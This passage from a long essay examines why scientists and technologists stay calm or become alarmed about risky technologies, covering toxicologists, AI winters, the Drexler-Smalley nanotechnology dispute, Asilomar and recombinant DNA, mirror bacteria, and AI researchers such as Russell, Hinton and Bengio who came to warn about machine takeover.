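The British survey suggests that some of this selection was going on. Academics rated the risks of prescription drugs and workplace chemical pollution higher than industrial toxicologists did, as the theory of financial interest predicts. But they also rated the risks of alcohol and suntanning higher. Since few employers of toxicologists make money from suntanning, many of the industrial toxicologists may just have been less fearful people.

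Sex explains only part of the difference. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38 percent of the academics and 23 percent of those in industry. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept that animal cancers predict human ones, the higher share of women in universities would explain only about 3 points of the 10-point gap between academics and industry.

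Values could also influence both a scientist's opinions and her choice of employer. In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) compared scientists at federal nuclear laboratories with members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry. They expected people who valued equality, or who distrusted decisions made by experts, to want stricter limits on radiation. Someone with those values might well avoid working at a weapons laboratory.

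Interests have more influence where the evidence is unclear. Neil and colleagues called the differences between employers "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity", and *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values affect their judgements most at the limits of their expertise. Toxicologists could study rats, but nobody in 2000 had data on machine takeover. An AI researcher's interests could therefore have influenced her opinion more than a toxicologist's did, but no survey at the time compared AI researchers by employer.

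### The price of promising too much

For academic AI researchers, reputation was probably the more important asset, because grants depended on it. Their field had damaged its reputation by promising too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. He concluded in his 1973 report that AI had not delivered the major results its researchers had promised, and support shrank to a few universities. Donald Michie, who published his poll of computer scientists the same year, was one of the researchers who suffered most. The American Defense Department's research agency also cut its spending on AI in the 1970s.

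Money returned to AI in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. A panel at AAAI's 1984 conference discussed the danger that disappointed sponsors would cause an "AI winter". Three years later, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Many expert systems had turned out to be expensive to maintain, and ordinary computers could run them almost as well.

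These collapses made it risky to warn about intelligent machines as well as to promise them, because a warning that machines could take over implied that they would be very capable. To a sponsor who remembered Simon's forecast, it would have sounded like another boast. A researcher who wanted a grant for a handwriting-recognition program had good reason to mention neither utopia nor catastrophe.

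In 2005 John Markoff wrote in *The New York Times* that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". The British government's 1983 research programme called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a label that people in the field commonly attribute to the damage Lighthill had done.

The reports are credible, but the habit of avoiding the term was far from universal. AAAI kept "artificial intelligence" in its name throughout, and so did the MIT laboratory that Rodney Brooks directed. Markoff wrote "some", which could mean a handful or half the profession. Researchers also had innocent reasons for using other names. "Speech recognition" is a more precise term for work in that field, and people tend to stop calling a program AI once it works reliably.

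Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil risked looking foolish by making far more extravagant forecasts than the one that had embarrassed Simon. But Minsky was famous and had a permanent post, and Kurzweil had his own companies. A doctoral student looking for her first job was in a much weaker position to take that risk.

The worried answers to Michie's poll and the inaction of the researchers at Lake Como may reflect a gap between private opinion and public behaviour in 1972, but the evidence is weak at best because the two groups were mostly different people. The funding collapses also gave researchers honest reasons to doubt the next forecast.

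### Drexler against Smalley

The best-documented case of scientists distancing their field from a frightening idea comes from nanotechnology. Sociologists call this boundary work, a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983 for scientists' efforts to mark some claims or people as outside real science. Scientists can do this partly for money and authority, but the people they exclude may also be wrong.

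Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a form of carbon whose molecules are hollow balls. He read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the early 1990s and later said it had started his interest in nanotechnology. But in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that Drexler's molecular assemblers could never work.

Smalley first explained why assemblers would have to copy themselves. A single machine placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make an ounce or so of anything, so a useful factory would need enormous numbers of them. He then gave two reasons why they could not be built, which he called the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold all the atoms around where the bond forms, perhaps a dozen. Its fingers would also be made of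 atoms, so they would not all fit in the space. And the atom being moved would often stick to the finger and could not be released.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell, join smaller molecules in a set order without gripping each atom separately. In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting his work by attacking a machine Smalley had made up.

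*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published their exchange on 1 December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he objected that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. If assemblers had the same limits, they could not build most of what Drexler had promised.

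Drexler answered that he was proposing something more like a tiny factory than a biological system. Conveyors and rigid arms would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and he referred readers to the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as the chemist wants, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. Many surrounding atoms also have to move in the right way, and he thought only something like an enzyme in a liquid could control that movement.

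Smalley ended by turning from chemistry to children's fears about nanotechnology. He had spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and invited them to write essays on the subject. Nearly half of the thirty best essays assumed that self-copying machines were possible, and most of those writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised the children that no such monster would exist.

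The promise held only if he was right about the chemistry. If self-copying assemblers were possible, the children were right about the danger, and reassuring them would only make them less prepared.

A great deal of money was at stake. Two days after the date on the magazine, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Smalley had campaigned for federal funding and had cofounded a company that made carbon nanotubes. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had featured a swarm of murderous nanomachines, and newspapers had reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Supporters of the research had seen what public resistance did to genetically modified crops and did not want nanotechnology to meet the same resistance. An earlier version of the bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, but the final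 law called for one on molecular self-assembly, a more conventional branch of chemistry.

In a 2011 paper in *Social Studies of Science*, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin argued that the dispute helped decide who could speak for nanotechnology and whose work counted as part of it, which affected funding and legislation. In their account, the magazine was an active participant. Although it was neither a refereed scientific journal nor an ordinary newspaper, it presented the dispute as a scientific debate, which helped chemists claim nanotechnology as their subject and marginalize Drexler.

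But Smalley might have excluded Drexler's assemblers because they would not work. More than twenty years later, nobody has built one. Researchers have used microscopes with very fine tips to move single atoms and form single bonds, so positioning molecules mechanically is not hopeless in principle, but making a machine that builds another machine this way is far harder. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed Drexler's approach and concluded that scientists could not yet reliably predict what such systems could do. This conclusion was less dismissive than Smalley's, but it gave no reason to expect grey goo soon.

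Smalley may have had an interest in stating his objections loudly because of his company and the new law, but that doesn't affect whether his arguments about atoms and bonds were correct. Money better explains why chemists with similar doubts might state them in public, and why a young researcher might hesitate to disagree.

The dispute began after Joy's essay, so it can't explain why anyone was calm in 2000. The physicists who told Joy around 1990 that nanotechnology might not work had no national programme to protect, so their doubts look like ordinary scientific judgement.

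### When alarm pays

Opponents of the critics reply that if self-interest is a reason to distrust people who are calm about a technology, it is also a reason to distrust people who warn about it. Warnings attract attention and donations, and a company that calls its own product dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful.

By 2025 there was plenty of evidence that people could make money while warning about the dangers of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached the *New York Times* bestseller list that autumn with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In April 2025 investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, though it had no product. They probably invested mainly because of cofounder Ilya Sutskever's research record, but the company's concern with safety evidently had not deterred them.

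In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. Anthropic had long warned about the dangers of the systems it was building. Rules that require expensive testing can protect a large company because smaller rivals have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a political group that supported AI regulation.

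A sincere company might have made the same gift, so we can't infer the motive from it. There was also more money opposing strict regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed strict state AI laws, had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives. If alarm were simply good marketing, we would expect most AI companies to support strict regulation, but many lobbied against it.

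Funding for work on these dangers was much scarcer in 2000. Joy won a great deal of attention, and some money did later go towards the dangers he had described. Kleiner Perkins, an investment firm where he had become a partner, set up a $200 million fund in 2006 for companies working on defences against pandemics and biological weapons. But that fund was for biology, and Joy was already rich and famous before he wrote about extinction. A young roboticist who shared his fears in 2000 would have found almost nobody willing to pay her to study them, and might have had trouble explaining them at her next job interview.

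## Genetic engineers and the alarm they raised in 1974

In 1974, a quarter of a century before Joy's essay, leading geneticists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and everyone did for about seven months. Like the calm technologists of 2000, these geneticists were ambitious and absorbed in their work, and they expected it to do a great deal of good. Their decision to speak up shows that those traits alone are not enough to keep experts quiet.

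By 2000 most geneticists no longer feared the experiments they had once put off. Their field therefore offers evidence about how experts become alarmed and how they calm down.

### An experiment with a tumour virus

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, writes that Pollack feared putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

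Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in people. Some batches of polio vaccine had contained it because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey cells. Millions of people had received the vaccine without any obvious rise in cancer. Berg consulted other scientists, decided he could not be sure the experiment was safe, and put it off that autumn. He also knew that many of the people now handling viruses were biochemists who thought of them as chemical reagents. They had not learned microbiologists' safety habits, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

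Joining DNA from different species soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen had used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, called for a discussion of the dangers, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them.

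The Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, and some planned to use them for the kind of tumour-virus work he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. In April 1974 he and six other scientists met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Berg told Discover they concluded that they didn't know whether there was any danger, and that the honest thing to do was to write "a letter to our friends".

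*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) appeared as a letter in *Science* that July. Its 11 signers included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, in forms that did not already exist in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

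The genetic engineers wrote in 1974 that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some of the experiments they wanted to delay were scientifically worthwhile. They gave no probability of disaster and, unlike Joy, did not suggest that humanity might die out. But they publicly called for the work to stop temporarily, which almost no roboticist did in 2000.

### Matching precautions to risk

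About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, roughly 90 of them from the United States and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg chose whom to invite. David Baltimore, a virologist from MIT, warned them on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They argued for three days. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could start an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without strict rules on particular kinds of experiment. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

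Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, proposed what he called biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria and viruses too feeble to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that could follow an accident and predicted that the government would step in. Fredrickson thought their warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun, so their agreement the next day came partly from self-interest as well as caution.

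Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the statement's main principle, that the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
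| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low in the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to useful drugs | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |
| Too high for now | Copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Wait for better containment |

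The NIH turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976. For some experiments it required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size. The scientists therefore still needed gloves and airlocks.

### How geneticists calmed down

The controversy continued despite the rules. Some people wanted to ban the research, members of Congress proposed laws to control it, and towns with university laboratories held angry meetings. By 1977 Berg hardly had time for his own experiments, according to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of.

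Congress passed none of the bills, and the evidence began to suggest that the danger was small. Most of the work used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* descended from bacteria that a Stanford patient carried in the 1920s. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists dismissed the fear that K-12 could easily become an epidemic germ. The NIH greatly eased the rules for it in January 1979, according to the introduction to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. A year later it lowered the physical precautions for some of these experiments again. By then about 80 percent of all studies used the strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

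Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments in 30 years without any documented harm to public health. They had also found that genes move between species in nature, which made the combinations made in laboratories look less strange. If 300 million similar experiments had caused no harm, we could be about 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 100 million would. Luck could hardly explain a record this long, although people often relax after harmless outcomes that were due to luck.

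That record covers people who were trying not to make anything dangerous, so it could not rule out the deliberately released plague that Joy feared. He also feared accidents, and in 2001 Australian researchers reported a worrying one. They had added a gene to mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, but the modified virus killed even many vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but the same modification might work on a virus that does.

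Watson drew a much broader lesson from the 1970s. He wrote that scientists should never delay an experiment with clear benefits because of dangers that nobody can measure. He thought people could react rationally only to real risks, not hypothetical ones. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the passage without a date, but it probably comes from a 1999 essay in *Time*.

A danger that nobody can measure may still be large, yet under Watson's rule any precaution against it is a mistake. The rule would have excluded the 1974 pause, however the experiments turned out, because nobody could quantify the danger at the time. It would also have excluded any precaution against machine takeover, which nobody could quantify in 2000 either. The pause and the safety rules probably delayed the research by two or three years at most, which seems a reasonable delay for finding out how large the danger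 was.

### Twenty-five years later

In February 2000, two months before Joy's essay appeared, more than 60 scientists and scholars returned to Asilomar to mark the anniversary. The Los Angeles Times' *Gene Therapy Called Too Risky* (2000) reported that high-school students were by then doing the basic experiments that had once frightened the field's leaders.

The leaders did worry about gene therapy. The previous September an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, had died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The director of the institute that ran the trial had founded a company that paid for part of the institute's work. After the death, medical centres reported 691 serious adverse effects in gene therapy experiments to the NIH, and a congressman's review found that they had reported 652 of them late. Baltimore said at the anniversary meeting that he and others were asking,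 "What the hell are we doing putting these things in people?"

Several of the original participants blamed money. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, quoted Fredrickson's complaint that entrepreneurs were keeping unfavourable results secret by calling them "proprietary". Singer said nobody in 1975 had foreseen venture capital, or researchers who invested in their own work, oversold it and kept quiet about adverse effects. These are senior scientists' impressions, and people often remember their youth as a more honest time. But the late reports are hard evidence that many researchers failed to disclose harm when they should have, even if carelessness was sometimes to blame.

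The participants disagreed about whether another Asilomar could work. Singer argued that the public would have been more likely to accept genetically modified food if agricultural scientists had held a similar conference and agreed on the risks. Other scholars objected that when scientists regulate themselves, they avoid an open public debate. The bioethics scholar J. Benjamin Hurlbut later made this argument more strongly in an essay excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*. He thought self-regulation could win acceptance in the short run but had eventually led to distrust.

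Berg came to doubt that anyone could repeat his success at Asilomar. In 1975 the scientists disagreed about the risks but all wanted the research to continue, so they had a reason to compromise. He thought later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and modified crops, involved too much economic self-interest and too many ethical differences. The nanotechnologist Lewis (2009) attributed Asilomar's success to the organisers' decision to discuss only safety, which science could in principle settle. He added that safety had turned out not to be much of a problem and had little to do with what made the public uneasy.

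### Food, human nature and plague

In 1999 and 2000 the public worried mostly about food. British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own brands, and several European governments blocked approvals of new modified crops. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists cut down part of a field of modified maize in Norfolk, and the following year a jury acquitted them. In September 2000 American campaigners reported that taco shells contained a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed.

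Many scientists saw little to fear in these crops. The plant biologist Peggy Lemaux spoke about their history at the Asilomar anniversary, and her *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2000) began with farmers' long record of changing plants through selective breeding. The comparison is fair within limits, but it would not reassure someone worried about who owned the seeds or whether officials were telling the truth. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably killed people.

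Berg found it paradoxical that countries kept modified food out while accepting medicines made with the same techniques. Shoppers may have been weighing the benefits sensibly. Diabetics need insulin, whereas the first modified crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a tiny risk.

Some critics worried much more about what genetic engineering would do to people if it worked well. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature. Rich parents who could choose their children's genes, he warned, might undermine this equality. He wanted governments to permit treatments for disease but regulate attempts to improve healthy people. The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that a girl whose parents had bought her talents could never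 be sure that her achievements were her own. He also expected competition to leave parents little choice but to engineer their children, as each year's children made the previous year's look out of date.

Geneticists had heard such worries before Asilomar. In 1970 Berg had dinner at Singer's home with Leon Kass, who soon published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology and continued their conversation by letter. Kass later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, with Fukuyama as a member. The organisers of Asilomar left these questions out of the 1975 meeting. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against modified crops, approvingly quoted the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organisers had dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg defended this by saying that redesigned humans were still far in the future, and that the organisers expected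 people to deal with such issues as they came closer.

Joy shared some of Fukuyama's fear and warned that people might re-engineer themselves into separate and unequal species. But his central fear about genetics was an engineered plague, which had little to do with seed prices or children's talents. A geneticist in 2000 could therefore truthfully say that modified soybeans were safe to eat without addressing that fear. Her safety record would not reassure Fukuyama or McKibben either, because reliable techniques would bring the future they feared closer.

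### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists raised another alarm in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to build. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

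Immune systems detect and destroy germs partly by recognising the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might find enough food to spread, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and thought the damage would be hard to undo once a mirror bacterium had established itself.

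Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. She and her colleagues thought building mirror bacteria would take at least another decade, but recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

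Two months later, scientists and historians met at Asilomar again for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The meeting began on the beach, where about 75 people took turns throwing sand into a pit as a symbolic burial of the 1975 conference, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2025). Luis Campos, the historian who helped organise the anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original had become a "mythical sort of event". Participants discussed new dangers, including mirror life.

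Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers largely agreed that a complete mirror bacterium should not be made, but disagreed about how early in the work to stop. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make it easier to produce mirror proteins for medicine but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some chemists thought the danger was too remote to justify restricting their work.

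### Why they did not keep quiet

The two alarms are a fairly hard test of the proposed explanations for expert calm, and the optimism explanation does poorly. The 1974 signatories expected recombinant DNA to help solve important practical problems, yet they still asked for a pause. If people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling, as the affect heuristic implies, enthusiasts like them should have been among the last to worry.

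Disbelief better explains what happened in 1974. Berg was worried by 1971, but most of his field took up the question only after EcoRI had made it easy to join DNA from different species. Joy similarly changed his mind after he heard about molecular electronics. The mirror-life warning does not fit this pattern, because its signatories spoke up about something they thought was at least ten years away. Evidently, even a distant danger can alarm experts if they can already describe it in detail.

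Who worried first gives some support to the idea that habituation and professional training reduce alarm. Pollack was 31 and Mertz was a new graduate student, while Anderson, who had spent his career on epidemics, was scornful of the letter. Anderson may have grown used to germs, or he may have known more about them, and later experience supported his view. But Berg was also experienced, and he changed his plans because of Pollack's objection. The signatories were highly trained insiders too, so technical training does not always stop people from considering the effects of their work. It may have narrowed their concern to laboratory safety, since they left questions of inequality and human nature to others.

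The geneticists had several advantages over a worried roboticist in 2000. They could describe a particular danger, such as a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus's genes, and name the experiments that would create it. They could also suggest precautions, such as using weakened bacteria, that allowed most of the work to continue. A roboticist who feared machine takeover could not have said which robots not to build, and had no equivalent of the weakened bacteria.

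The geneticists also belonged to a small community. Baltimore (2022) recalled that while the Academy was slow to respond, Berg "called a few people" and put a committee together. Most American laboratories depended on the NIH, which could later enforce the rules by withholding grants. Everybody paused at once in 1974, so nobody who complied saw a rival finish a forbidden experiment first. Joy wanted companies worldwide to give up whole fields, perhaps forever, which a few scientists who knew one another could not arrange.

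The influence of money is harder to assess because the signatories had less of it at stake than biotechnologists did in 2000. They accepted the risk of delayed research and lost prestige, but Boyer did not cofound Genentech, the first big company based on their methods, until 1976. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria either when biologists warned against them in 2024. Neither case shows whether experts would raise the same alarm about a product already making them rich.

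## Technologists who later became alarmed

A few of the most eminent researchers in artificial intelligence began to warn about it when it was already making some people in their field rich. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks without much fear of machine takeover, and in 2023 both said publicly that they had changed their minds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had begun giving warnings around 2014. As with Joy, what changed shortly before these experts became alarmed is a clue to what had kept them calm.

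### The trouble with converts

Most of the evidence is what these men remember about their former opinions, and people are bad at remembering those. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the odds of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher odds than they had given for outcomes they believed had happened.

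People who expect to have changed may instead exaggerate how much they did. Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported in 1984 that students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, though the course did not improve their grades. A technologist who later became alarmed might therefore understate or exaggerate his former calm, so a record from the time is better evidence than his memory. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, asks whether even Hinton understood then how powerful his approach was. Press reports can also be wrong. The BBC reported in a 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anybody that.

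Converts are also an unrepresentative sample. If 50 researchers in a field of 1,000 become alarmed and another 50 calm down, the overall level of concern stays the same, but the first 50 will probably be invited onto television more often. Some people do become less alarmed, such as James Watson, who signed the geneticists' letter in 1974 and was soon calling the pause silly.

### Stuart Russell

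Russell is the least clear case of someone who changed his mind. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, and its first edition, in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. He then spent most of the next two decades on ordinary AI research.

In May 2014 Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published a warning about AI in *The Independent*. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, we would not just tell it to call when it got here, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI. Recent progress seems to have partly influenced the timing, since they mentioned self-driving cars, phone assistants and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. By Bart Selman's account, many other AI researchers were becoming less relaxed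 at about the same time.

Later that year Russell answered an essay by Jaron Lanier, who still thought fears of AI were a myth. Russell recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. He also described how a machine could do great harm without ill will. If its goal depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes. A program whose only goal is to maximize a factory's output will poison a river for a tiny gain.

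In *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell proposed building machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a household robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 20 points or −30 points to its owner. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets her switch it off when she objects, the average is 10, so it has a reason not to disable the switch. This assumes that she can judge whether the action is good for her. The idea gave worried researchers an alternative to stopping work, as weakened bacteria had done for the geneticists.

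Russell also reviewed the reasons colleagues had given him for not worrying, some of which he thought they would regret. To those who said it was too soon to worry, he replied that nobody would say this about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He had long known the basic argument and had not disbelieved its logic, but he came to see the problem as more urgent.

### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2015 Hinton told Raffi Khatchadourian of *The New Yorker* that he did not expect machines to match people before 2070. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

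Hinton expected some harm but carried on because the work was exciting, which is a good example of the absorption Joy described.

"I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. By his account, in early 2023 he asked PaLM, a Google language model, to explain a joke he had just made up, and it did. He had been telling people for years that this was a long way off. He also said he had expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years and now thought it would more likely take five to 20. Counted from 2023, the earlier estimate runs from 2053 to 2073, which agrees fairly well with what he had said in 2015, so his memory of it seems sound.

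An argument about how models share knowledge also helped change Hinton's mind. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He came to think they might be better in one respect, because many copies of a model can run on different computers and immediately share what each one learns, while people have to teach one another slowly. Bengio, who found this argument convincing, puts the rate of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reciting the strengths of a trillion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years, compared with less than three minutes over a link carrying 100 billion bits per second.

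Computers could already copy files in 1985, though, so Hinton could have made this argument for most of his career. It probably alarmed him in 2023 because AI systems had by then learned enough for copying them to matter.

He left Google that May. Fortune reported that he resigned to share his concerns, while Brown mentions his age, 75, as another reason. He said that his opinion had changed only recently and that he didn't think Google had done anything wrong, so his case isn't good evidence that employers silence people. His job may have delayed his warning by a few months.

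Speaking out could also damage a technologist's reputation, a risk that Hinton could take more easily than a doctoral student could. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* describes how Aaron Brindle, who had long handled the press for Hinton at Google, gently advised him that joining the doomsayers could overshadow everything else he had done. Hinton replied that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to squander it, since you can't take it with you when you die.

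### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gave the most detailed account in an essay he published on his website in August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that for most of a career that began in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses of his research, because the results seemed so far from human ability and the work was academic. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and might work quite differently by then, so he saw little point in designing safeguards for it. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he went on with his own work, much like the people who told Joy that such questions were for bioethicists.

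He had also read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out. He understood the argument, and it made him more aware of the danger, but he still thought the danger was far in the future and felt good about his work.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its mistakes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. He had expected that improvement to require new ideas, including some of his own, but it had probably come mainly from more computing power and better training. He now estimated with 90 percent confidence that human-level AI was five to 20 years away. That spring he signed a public letter calling for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, and after reading more about safety he concluded that nobody knew how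 to make such systems controllable.

Bengio knew Russell's argument for about four years without becoming alarmed, then became alarmed within months of seeing the machines. His case is unusually clear support for the view that disbelief in the machines keeps technologists calm, because his tenure at the University of Montreal, his training and his hope for great benefits did not change.

Bengio himself thought there was another reason. He wrote that people want to believe their work is good and find it painful to think they may have contributed to something terribly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. He described himself as "looking the other way". He may be right, but someone who sincerely expects human-level AI to take a hundred years has little danger to avoid thinking about. And if self-regard had been the main obstacle, it should have been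 harder to overcome after 37 years than it was.

Bengio also wondered why colleagues who knew the same facts disagreed so strongly. He compared them to machine-learning models that fit the same data but make very different predictions where data are lacking. The numbers 1, 2, 4 fit both a rule of doubling and a rule of adding one, then two, then three. The tenth number is 512 under the first rule and 46 under the second. Researchers who commit to different rules will each find the other side foolish, so he wanted them to keep giving some weight to both.

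Some of the disagreement is about what caution means. Bengio cites Szilard's recollection that in 1939 Enrico Fermi saw perhaps a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction and thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions.

Douglas Hofstadter, who ran the Stanford symposium in 2000, also became alarmed later. At the time, he described a takeover by intelligent machines as one way the world might end. In a 2023 interview he said he had not worried much in the past because such machines seemed so far away, and that new AI systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

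### Worried people who built the laboratories

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after decades in the field, but others were worried before they joined it, and joined partly for that reason. Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped found OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety left and started Anthropic in 2021.

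They reasoned that someone would build these machines, so it should be people who took the danger seriously. This reasoning requires a lot of optimism about what careful people can do, and its conclusion also suits anyone who would enjoy the work and the salary.

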